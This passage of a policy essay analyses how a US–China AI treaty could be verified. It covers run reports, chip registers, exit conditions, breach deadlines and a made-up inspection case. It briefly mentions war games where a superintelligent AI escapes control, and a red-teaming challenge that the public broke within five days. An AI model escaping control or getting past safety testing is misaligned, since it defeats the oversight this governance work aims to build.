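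The claim about joint trials has the best evidence. Scientists spent two decades testing methods that negotiators later built into the nuclear test-ban treaty. Trials could also find faults in AI verification. For example, chip errors alone could make many honestly reported segments of a training run fail an exact comparison. If two governments learned this in a trial, they could agree on how to handle it. Otherwise, they might first learn it during a pause and accuse each other of cheating.

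A baseline would also be useful, at least for chips. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling could leave the Chinese government unable to say where some of the chips in its own country are. Even if both governments wanted a deal, China could not then prove that the missing chips were not in a secret project. A domestic inventory before negotiations began would help with this.

It would also shorten the risky period at the start of a treaty. In the 120 days that the draft allows for registration, an undeclared cluster of 20,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80 times the treaty's limit. Reports on training runs would help less, because they cover only declared sites.

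There is much less evidence about small limits. No two states have yet traded temporary limits on AI, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 involved only one government. A successful trial might also be misleading, because a state that gives up a model for a week loses little by complying. Its compliance is weak evidence of what it would do when cheating could win it the AI race.

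War games offer suggestive evidence that it helps to have institutions already in place. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 of these exercises, in which people play governments and companies. Players often agreed to a radical shutdown, but usually too late, for instance after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. This supports preparing early, though the group designed the games already expecting AI to become dangerous quickly.

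Kokotajlo also cites the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from hostility to constant military coordination after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. This example is partly evidence against the need for groundwork, since the two countries had done little to prepare for an alliance. But they could fight Germany together without inspecting each other's factories, whereas a pause would depend on inspections from the first day.

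### Why governments might refuse even the first steps

A country that is ahead has the least to gain from exchanging warnings. Kokotajlo tentatively expects the United States to be the more reluctant party for this reason, although Chinese leaders may also see no need for a deal if they expect their position to improve with time. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, doubts that China will see itself as losing. It puts the American lead at about eight months and notes China's advantages in electricity, robots and much of manufacturing. In a reply, Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but argues that the United States would then have more.

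The best argument for persuading a reluctant leading state to accept reporting is that its lead may not last. A government unsure of its lead might give up some secrecy now in exchange for warning of rivals' training runs later. But the warning has to come early enough for the government to respond. If a state gives 30 days' notice of a run that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips, its rival has 59 days until the model is finished. In that time, the rival could reassign chips it already has, but it couldn't build a new frontier data center.

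The terms of a larger deal are harder to settle. Friedman argues that Plan A attracts China by offering it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% to 35% by 2040 under Plan A, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%.

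Run reports largely avoid this problem because they don't require transferring algorithms or chips, so governments could agree on them without first deciding who should lead. That helps with the early steps, but it also means successful reporting would leave the main dispute about a pause unresolved. Friedman suggests pairing some steps with conditional relief from export controls, which would at least start bargaining over relative power on a small scale.

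Declarations could also help an attacker. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that data centers in known places are easier to disable if a state breaks the treaty. They think intelligence agencies already know where the largest ones are, so disclosing those locations would do little harm. A full register would reveal much more, including smaller sites and how their chips are connected.

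New START required similar disclosures about missiles, but the United States and Russia also had missile submarines that could survive an attack and strike back. Friedman notes that data centers offer no such protection. A government that feared losing its data centers might act first in a crisis. States could reduce the danger by limiting early reports to the dates and approximate sizes of runs, but this would make the baseline less useful.

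### When small steps get in the way

Partial measures may replace stronger ones. A government could point to a year of accurate reports as proof that its rival is restrained, even though nobody has searched for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues see a related risk in registering the largest clusters before smaller ones, because each delay gives a state more time to hide chips.

Past treaties give mixed evidence on whether a limited agreement makes a fuller one easier. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions, and a treaty covering them took another 33 years. The partial ban may have reduced the pressure for a complete one, but the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on inspections, so a complete ban may not have been possible at the time.

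Efforts to protect the ozone layer went better. Finke explains that the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed countries to research but did not require them to cut emissions. The Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Finke cautions that ozone loss was slow and fairly steady, while AI development is fast and accelerating. For AI, he would therefore start with limits in place and leave only the rules for relaxing them until later.

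The pace of AI development may be the most serious objection. In July 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. A process that took two decades, as seismic research did, would finish far too late.

Better algorithms would also make the inspectors' task harder during the preparation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the compute limit needed to hold back the same capability would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years.

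Friedman draws the opposite lesson from the lack of time, arguing that rushing to a treaty doesn't solve the problem if the verification tools aren't ready. Plan A goes from immature prototypes to accounting for nearly all the world's AI chips in about three years, although its own assessment describes core verification work as not started or not on track.

These are reasons to do the groundwork alongside negotiations, with deadlines, rather than require each stage to succeed before the next begins. States could test taps and recomputation at a few sites while registering chips everywhere else. They could also agree in advance that a certain capability or incident would trigger talks on a pause, even if the trials weren't finished.

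### How limits would end

A state may hesitate to accept even a small limit if it can't see how the limit will end. Finke surveyed eight international agreements, including nuclear, environmental and naval ones, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt instead with members that wanted to leave early. For AI, Finke assumes a cap on training compute that rises in steps as parties meet agreed conditions. He grades seven kinds of condition by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and how well similar rules have worked before.

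| Condition for relaxing limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that let one state withdraw | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
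| A condition that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The table shows a conflict between accuracy and ease of checking. Everyone can tell when five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety is more relevant but harder to judge. In a test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Governments that had relaxed a limit after the first result would have acted too early.

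An incident-free period is easy to define, but someone who wanted the limits to continue could cause an incident on purpose. An incident-free period would also be weak evidence about more capable models that nobody had yet been allowed to build.

Finke recommends that the agreement run for an initial five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and these would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could withdraw with four months' notice. The agreement is weakest in the fifth year, when a government that wanted to resume development could presumably reject both the conditions and an extension.

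Scher and colleagues set no end date and require a state that wants to leave to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This would make its departure much less dangerous for others, but a state powerful enough to leave may also be able to refuse to comply. Finke sets a shorter notice period in case a country outside the agreement could suddenly catch up.

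The AI Futures Project prefers a temporary halt because it expects any deal to collapse eventually. According to Friedman, the group estimates about a 48% chance that Plan A will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The group says it would favor a longer pause if it expected the agreement to be stable and thought that building more capable models early would do little for safety.

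Limits can also become more dangerous to lift over time. Under Plan A, AI software would advance slowly while the stock of chips kept growing. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes AI-driven research about five times faster, a burst of progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought therefore leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but destroying existing chips would be much harder.

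### From a suspected breach to a response

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The other side can request a challenge inspection if it finds the explanation unconvincing, or without waiting for an explanation. The accused state must open the site within 24 hours of the treaty council's approval. Penalties begin with extra monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

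These deadlines are short for a treaty, but the 20,000-chip cluster would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, so it could finish a forbidden run before its government had to acknowledge a complaint. Someone could then copy a two-terabyte model off-site over a 100-gigabit connection in less than three minutes. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same cluster 145 days, leaving plenty of time for a week of questions and inspections.

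Inspectors therefore need to catch a violation during training, when they can still stop the run and secure a small number of unfinished files. Once someone has copied the finished model, switching off the cluster no longer removes the capability, and any response can only punish the violator or slow its next project. Daley calls for checks during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and escalating consequences, such as closer inspection followed by loss of access to the other side's market.

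The draft treaty's council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own site or a finding that it had broken the rules. The other country could still gather intelligence, impose its own sanctions or use force, but it would lose the calmer options the council was meant to provide.

Plan A has a similar gap. In one of its scenes, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents threaten each other until they reach a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers no procedure for settling such disputes short of the two countries destroying each other's data centers. Kokotajlo replied that open research and a threat of destruction would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

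The threat to destroy both countries' new data centers may not be credible. If China caught the United States cheating, it could trigger the destruction or start racing too. Forethought points out that destruction would bring certain and enormous economic losses, while the United States might already have copied its best models elsewhere, so a Chinese government could easily decide to race. A violation would also be harder to establish than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because experts might argue for days over whether a training run was dangerous.

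Rollback could fill part of this gap. A halt that preserves the latest snapshot of a model costs little and is easy to reverse, so the parties can use it before they know whether anyone has cheated. Leaving the 20,000 chips idle wastes about $340,000 of their value each day. The halt could begin automatically unless both sides agreed to let training continue, so the accused state could not veto the first response. The Iran deal worked in a similar way, restoring sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise. Practice with reversible limits would be most useful here, because staff would already know how to stop a run, prove that the chips were off and start again.

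### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, State A declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s, lasting 145 days. It saves a snapshot and files a hash every hour. Each day, inspectors from State B pick one hour of training at random and repeat it on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, which takes about 20 hours. The parties have agreed on how much difference chip errors can cause between the original and repeated results, and on an automatic halt if State A can't promptly explain a larger difference.

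| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | One segment fails by far more than chip errors could explain. It looks as if someone has joined two different runs. State B raises the problem privately. |
| 61 | State A acknowledges the complaint but can't explain the failure. Its operators save a snapshot, file the hash and switch off the chips. |
| 62 | Inspectors count the chips, check the seals and read the maintenance records. They find that after a power fault, operators discarded nine hours of training and restarted from an earlier snapshot without reporting it. |
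| 63 | The inspectors repeat the failed segment from the correct snapshot, and the results match. |
| 71 | They finish repeating the nine discarded hours, which also match the hashes filed at the time. The run resumes, and State A agrees to report any future restart within a day. |

The ten-day halt costs State A about $3.4 million in lost chip value and delays its model. State B learns that the failure was an honest mistake, and both sides discover that their reporting rules did not cover restarts.

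If the nine hours had not matched, 180,000 chip-hours would have remained unexplained, enough for about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Under an agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap of that size might justify closer inspection and a longer halt. Under the MIRI draft, it would be a quarter of the amount needed for a forbidden run, and State B would have much more reason to suspect that the unexplained computation was part of a larger run.

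State A might also have refused to stop. State B would then have had 84 days before the planned end of training to seek sanctions, suspend its own obligations or prepare a response. On 100,000 chips, a refusal at the same point in the run would have left only 17 days. In either case, State A would already have had a model that was 42% trained, and State B could not have been sure that only one copy existed unless it had monitored the cables leaving the site.
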